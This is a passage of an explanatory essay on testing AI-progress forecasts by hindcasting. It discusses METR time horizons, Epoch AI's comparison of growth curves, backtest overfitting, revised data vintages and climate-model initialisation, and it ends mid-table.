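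The result of a hindcast also depends on the success rate used to define the time horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, describes horizons growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. A reader replied that at an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6 lies almost on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. A forecaster using that measure would have found the new model much less surprising.

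### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

To build the mathematics index, the researchers estimated the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together:

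probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula works like the one for the time horizon, except that the difficulty comes from the models' answers rather than the time a person needs.

The researchers then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the curves' formulas, t is time in years and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

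| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a trend with a single break wherever the data suggest it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t), which speeds up very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
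| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at a finite date |

A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, while an exponential curve on that scale means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI compared the curves with an expanding-window test. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring their errors again after each addition. The first window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured errors over several periods, but had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their root mean squared error (RMSE) in the six months after each window.

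Companies release models at irregular intervals, and several releases close together can look like faster progress. The analysis therefore used four versions of the data. One included only models that set a record, another included the main numbered releases of three companies, and two converted the records into daily values. All four versions led to the same main conclusions.

They also checked whether the ranking depended on a single model. They removed one observation at a time (or, for daily values, a tenth of the days) and ranked the curves again. If a curve beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials, they counted it among the best-performing curves. They describe this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

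Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI concludes that progress sped up but does not give a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

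### Why two lines did better

Suppose an index rises by 4 points every six months, with scores of 100, 104, 108 and 112. Developers then find a new way to train models, and the next four scores are 122, 130, 138 and 146. An expanding-window test gives these predictions for the next score.

| Scores available | Next score | One line predicts | Two lines predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 122 | 116.0 | 116.0 |
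| 5 | 130 | 124.8 | No prediction, because the new line has one point |
| 6 | 138 | 133.5 | 138.0 |
| 7 | 146 | 142.0 | 146.0 |

The single line stays too low because it is also fitted to the old scores. The two lines do better on the test because they predict perfectly once the new kind of model has two scores, but they miss the break by exactly as much as the single line does. This result shows that a forecaster should give up the old trend after a break, but it doesn't help predict the next one.

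Epoch AI's reasoning split has the same limitation. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Before then, there were no reasoning-model scores to fit a second line to, and nobody had reason to sort models into these two groups. In a window that ends in June 2024, the split is a single straight line through the non-reasoning models. The researchers fitted the curve only to early data, but they chose its form in 2026, when they knew where the break was. The piecewise line is a fairer test of what a forecaster could have done, because the fit estimates the break using only the data in the window.

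The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that happened at about the same time. Developers began to use more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Epoch AI says the distinction between reasoning and other models isn't perfectly clean, so the result cannot show which of these changes caused the acceleration.

The agreement of the three measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they cover many of the same models and mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects automatically, which makes the subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress may have sped up less in other kinds of work. The test also covers only June 2024 to April 2026, which contains fewer than four separate six-month periods, however many overlapping windows the researchers use.

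WeirdML is a useful exception, but it has two possible explanations. Developers may have done little to train models for a test that allows so few attempts and no tools, in which case the acceleration really was limited to certain skills. Or progress on WeirdML may also have accelerated, but the data were too sparse to show it, since WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

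### A forecast from a method chosen by hindcast

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used hindcasts to choose a method for forecasting how well language models would perform as agents, then made predictions for early 2026. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.

The paper compared six methods for predicting a model's benchmark score from either its release date or its training compute. Two methods predicted the score directly. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then used it to predict the score. One measure was PC-1, a single number that captures as much as possible of the variation in models' scores across several benchmarks. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers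 and choose the better one.

The method that starts from the release date and uses the Elo rating has two steps:

Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

In the first step, the researchers fitted a straight line only to models that were the best of their time. In the second, they fitted a curve to all models, using an S-shape so that the predicted score could not go above 100%.

The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The models were divided into four groups by release order. Each method was fitted to the first group and tested on the second, then fitted to the first two and tested on the third, and so on. These are the average errors for the best models, on a scale where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

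| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

In the backtest, forecasting from release date through PC-1 gave the smallest error. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which goes through Elo instead, because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. They preferred release date to compute partly because companies had stopped publishing how much compute they used.

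The forecasters made separate predictions for simple and strong tooling, because the software around a model can greatly affect its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple tooling and 62% with the best public system known to use it. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with simple tooling and 87% with strong tooling, which their introduction rounds to 55% and 85%.

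The highest score that companies had reported on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 was 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists the same model at 77.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that the maintainers of SWE-bench use to compare models under equal conditions. Outcomes for the other two benchmarks are the ones Epoch AI used to score the survey of forecasts for 2025.

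| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, strong tooling | 87% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple tooling | 54% | 77.8% |
| Cybench, strong tooling | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, little effort on tooling | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The forecast for strong tooling on SWE-bench Verified was close to the survey's median of 88%. It was six points too high but only slightly early, as Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026. The researchers' best guess for reaching 90% was March 2026, and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced that spring, at 93.9%.

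The forecast for simple tooling was 24 points too low. The researchers expected models with simple tooling to reach 90% in January 2028. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 97% with mini-SWE-agent by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months ahead of that forecast.

The main mistake was in the predicted gap between the two kinds of tooling, which Pimpale and colleagues expected to be 33 points but was about three for Opus 4.5. They had defined simple tooling as using no extra computation while answering, but reasoning models do much of that computation themselves. They warned that reasoning models might make the predictions too low, since nearly all the data came from the older kind of model. The break that Epoch AI later found therefore undermined the forecast soon after publication.

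The backtest could not have revealed this problem because its benchmarks did not require agents, so it did not test how much tooling would matter. Some of its test periods also lasted only two months, while the forecast was for almost a year ahead. For the three percentages in the table, the RMSE is about 17 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. Three related scores are too few to estimate the method's usual error, but the backtest figure was a poor guide to the error in this forecast.

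The outcome scores also have weaknesses. Companies report many of them themselves, which is why the programmer Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a run by the benchmark's own maintainers. Pimpale and colleagues stopped after 50 messages, and mini-SWE-agent may give a model more steps than that. Steel.dev warns that scores near the top may be a poor measure of ability if models have seen the solutions in training. This concern matters more for the 97% score than for the scores from early 2026.

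### Winning by luck

Eight curves, four measures and several time windows give a researcher many chances to find a good match. Suppose a curve has no skill, so whether it correctly predicts faster or slower progress in the next half-year is a coin toss. It has a 1 in 16 chance of being right four times in a row. If a researcher tries eight such curves and their results are independent, the chance that at least one is right every time is

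1 − (15/16)⁸ = 40%

If the researcher tries eight curves on each of four measures, the chance that at least one succeeds by luck rises to 87%. Someone who sees only the most accurate curve would think the method was excellent. Real curves overlap, so there are fewer independent attempts than curves, but the most accurate one still looks better than it is.

People in finance face this problem on a much larger scale, because a computer can test millions of trading rules on the same prices. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of several worthless rules should look. They used the Sharpe ratio, which is a rule's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. If every rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, then

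expected best ratio ≈ E(N) ÷ √(years of data)

where E(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten rules E(N) is 1.57, so after one year of data the best worthless rule should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57. For 45 rules E(N) is about 2.24. With five years of data the best of them should still have a ratio of about 1, and Bailey and colleagues therefore advise against trying more than 45 independent rules on five years of data.

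The usual defence against overfitting is to keep some data aside for a final test, but this often fails. The researcher usually knows what happened in the period kept aside. Someone who tries enough forecasting rules will also find one that passes the final test by luck. And a short series leaves too little data both for choosing a rule and for testing it. One recommendation is not to use this method with fewer than 1,000 observations, while a trend in AI ability may have a couple of dozen.

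*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposes a way to measure the risk of overfitting. Researchers divide the record into equal blocks, choose the method that performs best on half of them, and check how it ranks on the other half. They repeat this for every way of splitting the blocks in half. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen method ranks below the median on the other half.

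For example, here are the errors of three curves in four half-years.

| Curve | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Curve 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Curve 2 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

In half-years A and B, Curve 1 has the smallest total error, 8, compared with 9 for the line and 11 for Curve 2. In C and D it has the largest, 10, compared with 9 for the line and 8 for Curve 2. For all six ways of choosing two of the four half-years, whichever of the three has the smallest error in the chosen pair has the largest in the other pair, so the probability of overfitting is 100%. The straight line always comes second, so a researcher who used it without testing would do better than one who picked the option with the smallest error each time.

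In one of the paper's examples, the probability was 74%. Every winning rule had made money on the half of the data used to choose it, but about 78% lost money on the other half. For one real investment strategy, the probability was about 4%. The method works only if researchers include every rule they tried, and people who publish backtests seldom report how many they tried.

This procedure is poorly suited to a trend with a break, because it often uses later data to choose a curve and earlier data to test it. Epoch AI's expanding windows always test a curve on the data that came next, as a forecaster would have to. Epoch AI also published all eight curves, chose the six-month score beforehand, and reported the measure that did not speed up. These are good precautions against picking a winner by luck. But removing observations one at a time shows only that the result does not depend on a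 single model. It cannot correct for the fact that the researchers already knew about reasoning models when they chose the curves.

Publishing a prediction and waiting avoids both problems. In their earlier paper, Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who described a trading strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results six months later. Pimpale and colleagues did much the same for AI by publishing dated, numerical forecasts, so the ones that proved wrong are more informative than another backtest would have been.

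### Tasks with no trend to extend

All of these methods need scores that have already begun to rise. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation often works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. His example is a table of AI's abilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016. The table did not include answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, so extending its trends would have produced no forecast for any of them, though they were among the most prominent uses of AI by 2025.

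Low benchmark scores can mislead forecasters. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 1% to 2% in a year. A straight line through those two points reaches 90% after another 88 years, whereas an S-shaped curve reaches it in less than nine. The S-shaped curve is usually the better choice for a benchmark, but two points provide almost no evidence of whether it is right. If every model scores zero, there is no trend to extrapolate with either curve.

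Hindcasts can show only part of AI progress, because researchers can run them only on tasks that somebody measured. People seldom keep testing models on tasks that no model can do, so the available data leave out many of the abilities whose sudden appearance made past forecasts wrong. A method might predict the next score on every existing benchmark and still miss a new ability that turns out to matter more.

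Erdil thinks economists make this mistake when they estimate the effects of AI from the tasks it can do now. He criticises a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for an improved version of today's language models, but he expects AI in ten years to do many tasks that current models cannot do at all.

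For such tasks he would start from the human brain, which he estimates performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life. Developers can already afford that much computation, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with less than 10⁴⁵ operations, which he takes as an upper limit on the search. Developers have probably used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far. If the amount needed is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵, and the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three of the 15 orders, a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but argues that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

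Erdil's argument against relying on extrapolation is stronger than his case for replacing it with forecasts based on the brain. He gives several examples of extrapolations that failed, but does not count how often brain-based forecasts succeeded. His best-known example of one is Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which nobody can check yet, and Moravec's brain-based forecast for 2010 was wrong.

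## Using the data as they stood at the time

Even where there is a trend to extend, a hindcast may use corrected numbers that no forecaster had at the time. A data vintage is a data set as it stood on a given date. Testing a method on a later vintage can make the method look better than it is, but it can also make a good forecast look bad if someone changed the measure after the forecast was made.

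### Vintages in economics

Statisticians publish their first estimate of a country's output about a month after each quarter ends, then revise it for years as new data arrive and methods change. In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark (2001) assembled quarterly snapshots of American economic data from November 1965 onward to recover what forecasters could have known. Each snapshot contains what an economist could have looked up on the 15th day of the quarter's middle month. The one for August 1968, for example, gives output from early 1947 to the spring of 1968. The work took eight years, partly because old publications often printed revised figures without giving the date they became available.

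Some revisions were large. According to the figures available in 1995, American business investment grew by 5.7% a year between the end of 1989 and the end of 1994, but by 1999 that figure had been revised to 2.7%. Much of the difference came from a new way of adding up goods whose prices change at different rates. Statisticians had valued every year's purchases at 1987 prices, which gave too much weight to computers because they had become far cheaper since then. The new method keeps updating the prices.

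Revisions can also overturn a published finding. In 1978 the economist Robert Hall tested the theory that people plan their spending over a lifetime. If they do, last quarter's spending already reflects what they expect, so spending in earlier quarters should not improve a prediction of this quarter's. Hall's data agreed with the theory. Croushore and Stark repeated his test in a 1999 working paper, *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*. Using the data as they stood in May 1977, they got nearly the same result as Hall. When they used the February 1998 data for the same years, spending in the earlier quarters did improve the prediction (p = 0.02). Someone running a hindcast in 1998 could therefore have concluded that a forecaster in 1977 should have used the earlier quarters, although the data available in 1977 gave no good reason to.

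But a later vintage does not always make much difference. Croushore and Stark also ran a hindcast of output growth, using a simple formula that predicts growth from the previous four quarters. Each quarter, starting in 1965, they forecast average growth over the next year, once with the data available at that date and once with the data of August 1999. They compared the forecasts with three versions of the outcome. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

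| Figures used as the outcome | Forecasts from data of the time | Forecasts from 1999 data |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 data | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Data from one year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Last data before the next major revision | 2.80 | 2.85 |

Using the revised data as inputs did not improve the forecasts, perhaps because growth is so hard to predict from its own past that the revisions are small compared with the forecast errors. The choice of data to compare the forecasts with mattered much more. The same forecasts look 18% worse if the tester uses the last data before a major revision instead of the 1999 data. A tester could defend either choice, since it is debatable whether a forecaster should have to predict changes in statistical methods.

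Croushore and Stark doubted that this reassuring result would hold for other kinds of model. They cited a 1991 study by Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch of the index of leading indicators, meant to give early warning of changes in the economy. The index predicted output much worse in real time than it seemed to on revised data. In *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, Stark and Croushore (2002) warned that errors can be "deceptively lower" when a tester uses the latest data.

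### METR's revisions

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and has since changed both the tasks and the calculation.

In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily score well without doing the work. It also moved the tests to different software, which it thinks had a relatively small effect.

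METR first measured GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. On the new suite it was 3 hours 34 minutes, 55% longer. In March 2026 METR corrected its calculation, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the corrected figure for GPT-5 should lie between about 2 hours 51 minutes and 3 hours 34 minutes. The original figure still appears in the FAQ on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its current results.

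The new suite also affects the hindcast from February 2025 described earlier, which started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed a doubling time of 207 days. That calculation used the horizons from January 2026. Here it is again with METR's older values, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 56 minutes instead of 60.

| Model | Old suite: predicted and measured (minutes) | Miss in doublings | New suite: predicted and measured (minutes) | Miss in doublings |
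|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66 and 94 | 0.5 | 71 and 121 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97 and 138 | 0.5 | 104 and 214 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 140 and 289 | 1.0 | 150 and 320 | 1.1 |

The change of tasks accounts for about half of the prediction error for GPT-5. All three predictions lie inside METR's 95% confidence intervals for the measured horizons on the old suite, but just below the intervals on the new one. For GPT-5, the interval was 68 to 281 minutes on the old suite and 117 to 480 minutes on the new one. Somebody checking the 207-day trend in December 2025 therefore had little reason to reject it, but had good reason to do so two months later. METR considers the new suite an improvement, so the later conclusion may well be right, but nobody could have reached it from the earlier data.

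The revision also shortened the measured doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the newer models rose. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimate of progress the most relevant news in the update. But METR thinks some of the speedup probably comes from a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

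The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also exaggerated growth. METR explains that its curve-fitting program applied a penalty that grew with the square of β, the curve's steepness, which made the curves slightly too shallow. This made strong models' horizons too long, as occasional failures on easy tasks also do, and tended to make weak models' horizons too short. According to a forum commenter, tdko, the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12. With the uncorrected figure, the 207-day trend would have missed by 2.2 doublings instead of 1.9.

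### Corrected benchmarks

Mistakes in the questions or the marking can distort a benchmark's record in the same way. Epoch AI has corrected FrontierMath, and OpenAI found flawed tests in its audits of SWE-bench Verified.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and faulty tests reject every answer to 20 of them. A model that can solve 60% of the problems will score about 48%. It would score 60% once the maintainers repair the tests, but if its developer has withdrawn it, the 48% stays in the record next to the corrected scores of newer models. A hindcast that combines the old score with the corrected ones will overstate progress by 12 points.

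Flawed tests can also make a forecast look too optimistic. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified in the survey for 2025 was seven points too high, and some of that gap may have come from tests that rejected correct solutions. However, a later model reached 97%, so either few of the flaws block a correct solution or models pass the flawed tests for another reason, such as having seen the accepted solutions in training.

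The survey's FrontierMath forecast was about the uncorrected benchmark, so the fair comparison is with the uncorrected score. Scoring the forecast against the repaired version would test whether the respondents had foreseen the repairs.

### Scores that depend on later models

A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can change even if nobody has made a mistake. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They then looked for the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores at once:

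score = σ(α × (C − D))

This is the formula behind the mathematics index, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the model should score 50%.

Suppose an old model's most informative result is 50% on a benchmark with an estimated difficulty of 2.0, so the model's estimated capability is also about 2.0. Several new models then do well on every other benchmark but worse than expected on this one. Refitting the data raises the benchmark's estimated difficulty to 2.2 and the old model's estimated capability to about 2.2, although nobody has retested the old model. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, so this shift equals more than four months of progress.

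Shifts that affect every model equally do no harm, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Uneven shifts can still occur, particularly after a hard new benchmark appears. Nearly all the first models tested on it score close to zero, which Ho and colleagues think makes its difficulty look too high. As stronger models begin to succeed, the estimated difficulty should fall, and the estimated capabilities of the models tested earlier may shift with it.

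The list of models can change as well. Ho and colleagues include only models with results on at least four benchmarks, so an old model can join the list years after its release, when someone runs it on a fourth benchmark.

This matters for Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, whose first window for the ECI ended in June 2024. If the scores come from an index estimated in 2026, they reflect some later information even when the curves are refitted for each window. A strict test would also re-estimate the index for each window, using only results that were public by then. Estimating the index takes a few seconds, so this would be easy if the record includes the date of each result. It would still be a reconstruction, because the index did not exist in 2024 and its formula was chosen later.

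An example shows how much later information could matter. Suppose that, in the data of the time, the best scores in June 2023 and June 2024 were 1.50 and 2.05. A straight line through them predicts 2.60 for June 2025. If later results raise the 2024 score to 2.15, the line predicts 2.80. The revision of 0.10 moves the forecast by 0.20 because it raises both the starting point and the growth rate. If the outcome was 2.80, a hindcast using the revised data looks perfect, while a real forecaster using the original data would have been more than four months behind. A longer series of scores would reduce the effect.

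Several of Epoch AI's accelerating curves did almost as well as the top-ranked curve, so revisions of this size could change their order. Anyone who relies on the ranking should check which kind of scores it uses. The broader finding that progress sped up is less vulnerable to revisions, because it also appears in METR's time horizon. METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old values.

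### What the public record can support

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis he had planned. His preprint, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, instead audits the records of 62 AI systems as they stood on 12 August 2026. He selected the systems himself, so his percentages describe only that collection.

Testing a compute-based model such as Cotra's against the time horizon requires a compute estimate and a time horizon for the same systems, and only seven of the 62 have both. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, have no compute estimate. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained models anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon in Costa's data. A line through seven points from a few developers could fit very well without showing whether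 compute, better algorithms or something else caused the progress.

Costa took his time horizons from METR's current suite. METR had measured several open-weight models on the old one, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so a researcher who used both suites might have more than seven cases. But that requires a rule for converting old horizons into new ones. Costa estimated such a rule from seven models that METR had measured on both suites:

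log₂(new horizon) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

If the slope were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, one doubling on the old suite equals about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The old suite's doubling time since 2023, 165 days, therefore becomes 137 days (165 ÷ 1.206), close to the 131 that METR reported. But the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which gives converted doubling times from 119 to 162 days. A similar fit to the seven models in METR's January comparison gives a slope of about 1.26. Costa's slope may be lower because he collected his data after the March correction.

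This makes a hindcast back to 2019 difficult. Applying the rule to the whole period would shorten the 207-day doubling time to about 172 days, with a range from 149 to 203. However, the weakest models METR measured on both suites were versions of GPT-4, with horizons of several minutes, whereas GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. Like the old suite, the new one has 66 very short tasks, so GPT-2's horizon might hardly have changed.

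METR avoided the problem by keeping the old values for models from before 2023 and joining them to the new values for later ones. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but METR noticed that the joined trend was slightly less straight. Some of that bend may be artificial, because GPT-4's horizon fell on the new suite while earlier models kept their old values. This makes progress look slower up to GPT-4 and faster after it. Someone using a hindcast to look for an acceleration could mistake this effect for a real one.

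Converting scores between benchmarks also depends on the scale a researcher chooses. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages the slope was 1.31, so differences between models were larger on MMLU-Pro. After he converted the percentages to log-odds, the slope was 0.98, which suggests that MMLU-Pro lowered every model's score by a similar amount on that scale. He uses this comparison only as a warning, since the two tests require somewhat different skills.

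Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection, 52 (73%) come from METR. These appear to include two results for each of 26 models, its 50% and 80% time horizons. Counting each model once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45 (58%). Either way, most of the evidence depends on one set of tasks and one fitting program. When METR corrected its program in March 2026, many models' values moved together, so predicting twenty of them well amounts to passing far fewer than twenty independent tests.

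### What an archive should keep

Croushore and Stark filed every figure under the date an economist could have seen it. According to the survey *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, researchers have since made substantial progress on such data sets around the world. METR already does some of this for AI by keeping a dated log of changes, showing the old and new versions of its measure side by side, and publishing its code and raw data.

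An archive that allowed fair hindcasts of AI progress would need to store:

- the date on which each score became public, since researchers often test a model long after its release
- every version of each benchmark, including the questions, the marking program and any estimates of how long people need
- the result of every attempt, so that researchers can redo the calculation after a correction like the one in March 2026
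- the exact model, the software and tools it used, and how much computation it was allowed
- regular copies of the whole table of scores behind a joint index such as the ECI.

Publishing all of this immediately would let developers train their models on the questions. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason. An archive could store such tasks now and release them once the benchmark is no longer used.

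Researchers cannot run a new benchmark on a model that its developer has withdrawn, even if they saved its old scores. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January 2026, partly because some were no longer available. Anyone who replaces a benchmark should therefore run the old and new versions on the same models while they still can. Costa recommends retesting a fixed group of open-weight models, since researchers can keep their own copies. He calculates that a comparison like METR's would need about 31 shared models to reliably detect a 10% change in the slope. With seven, it can reliably detect only a change of about 25%.

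Forecasters also need to say which version of a measure will decide the outcome. METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its current suite, so it will probably need new tasks to settle Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for December 2026. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she gave about a 20% chance to a horizon above 40 hours. Suppose that METR replaces the suite again, that the two versions agree at one hour, and that the new one stretches the logarithmic scale by Costa's factor of 1.206. A horizon of 24 hours on the current suite would then become 46 hours, and an outcome at her median would look like one she had given less than a 20% chance.

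## Starting a model from a past observed state: the warming slowdown

In the early 2000s the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than the average climate projection, even though greenhouse gases kept accumulating. The trend from 2000 to 2013 was less than 0.04 °C a decade in the record that Meehl, Teng and Arblaster used for *Climate model simulations of the observed early-2000s hiatus of global warming* (2014). Critics called the mismatch a failure of the models.

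Several groups of climate scientists suspected a simpler problem, that the projections were missing the state of the ocean at the start of the period. They tested this with initialised predictions, which start a model from the observed climate on a past date. Some then used the same method to predict years that had not happened yet, so we can compare how well it predicted known and unknown outcomes.

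### Why the average projection missed the slowdown

A standard projection starts in the nineteenth century and runs forward under each year's forcings, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic dust. The temperature in year t has two parts:

T(t) = F(t) + N(t)

F is the response to the forcings, and N is natural variation, such as the slow exchange of heat between the ocean and the air. Every run has natural swings, but their timing is random because the run did not start from the ocean's observed state.

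The most important swing here is the Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation (IPO), a pattern of Pacific temperatures that changes phase every couple of decades. In its negative phase, the trade winds are stronger, the surface of the tropical Pacific is cooler, and more heat mixes down into deeper water. The planet keeps gaining heat, but less of it stays at the surface. The IPO was positive from the 1970s to the late 1990s and then turned negative.

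Suppose greenhouse gases warm the surface by 0.2 °C a decade, and a natural swing adds 0.15 °C in a warm decade and subtracts 0.15 °C in a cool one. If half of a model's runs are in a warm decade and half in a cool one, the first half warm by 0.35 °C, the second half warm by 0.05 °C, and the average is 0.2 °C. The real climate has only one history, and in a cool decade it warms by 0.05 °C. The model's average is then 0.15 °C too high, even though every run has the physics right.

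If the swings in n runs are independent, averaging divides their typical size by √n. Meehl and colleagues had 262 runs from 45 models, enough to shrink the swings by a factor of about 16. Climate scientists average the runs to isolate the effect of the forcings.

But averaging cannot remove an error that all the runs share. Meehl and colleagues acknowledge that the models could be too sensitive to greenhouse gases, or that several moderate volcanic eruptions may have cooled the planet more than the projections allowed for. Either error would also put the average above the observations, so we cannot tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

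### Ten runs that matched by chance

Ten of the 262 runs warmed as little from 2000 to 2013 as the real climate did. A model can therefore produce such a slowdown while greenhouse gases rise, so one slow decade does not refute the models. On average, these ten runs also had a cool tropical Pacific. This supports the Pacific explanation, since the researchers had selected the runs only by their global temperature.

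But nobody could have used these runs to predict the slowdown, because picking those ten required observations up to 2013. Meehl made the same point about his own result in *Progress on decadal climate prediction* (2014), published by UCAR, which manages his research centre.

Most of the matching runs soon stopped matching the real slowdown. Twenty-one runs had a slowdown from 2000 to 2012, but only ten had one from 2000 to 2013 and six from 2000 to 2016. At least 11 of the 21 runs that matched at the end of 2012 therefore no longer matched a year later, while the real slowdown continued.

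### How an initialised prediction works

Researchers first need a complete description of the climate on the start date, including the temperature and saltiness of the ocean at every depth. Nobody measures all of this, so they use a reanalysis, which fills the gaps by combining the available measurements with a model. They start several runs of the climate model from this state, varying the starting conditions slightly because small differences grow over time. The runs usually last ten years, and the researchers average the results.

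The copies start from the same state, so for the first few years their natural swings partly match each other and those of the real ocean. Averaging the copies therefore keeps some of the swing that averaging standard projections would remove.

When researchers run a model over past dates, they usually give it the forcings that occurred. Meehl and colleagues argue that a forecaster in the 1990s could have projected greenhouse gases well enough from earlier trends. But nobody can forecast a volcanic eruption years ahead.

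The main technical problem is drift. Every model has a climate of its own that differs somewhat from the real one. If a model's ocean is normally 0.3 °C too cold, a run that starts from the true temperature will tend to cool over the following years, whatever the real ocean does. Researchers estimate this error from predictions with other start dates and subtract it. WCRP's *Data and bias correction for decadal climate predictions*, a note from the World Climate Research Programme, gives the calculation:

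drift(τ) = average of (prediction − observation) at lead time τ, over all start dates

corrected prediction = prediction − drift(τ)

The lead time τ is the time since the start of the run, so year one and year five each have their own correction. Here is an invented example for year three, with ocean temperatures in °C.

| Start | Prediction for year 3 | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 17.72 | 18.00 | −0.28 |
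| 1980 | 17.83 | 18.15 | −0.32 |
| 1990 | 18.00 | 18.30 | −0.30 |
| 2000 | 18.20 | 18.40 | −0.20 |

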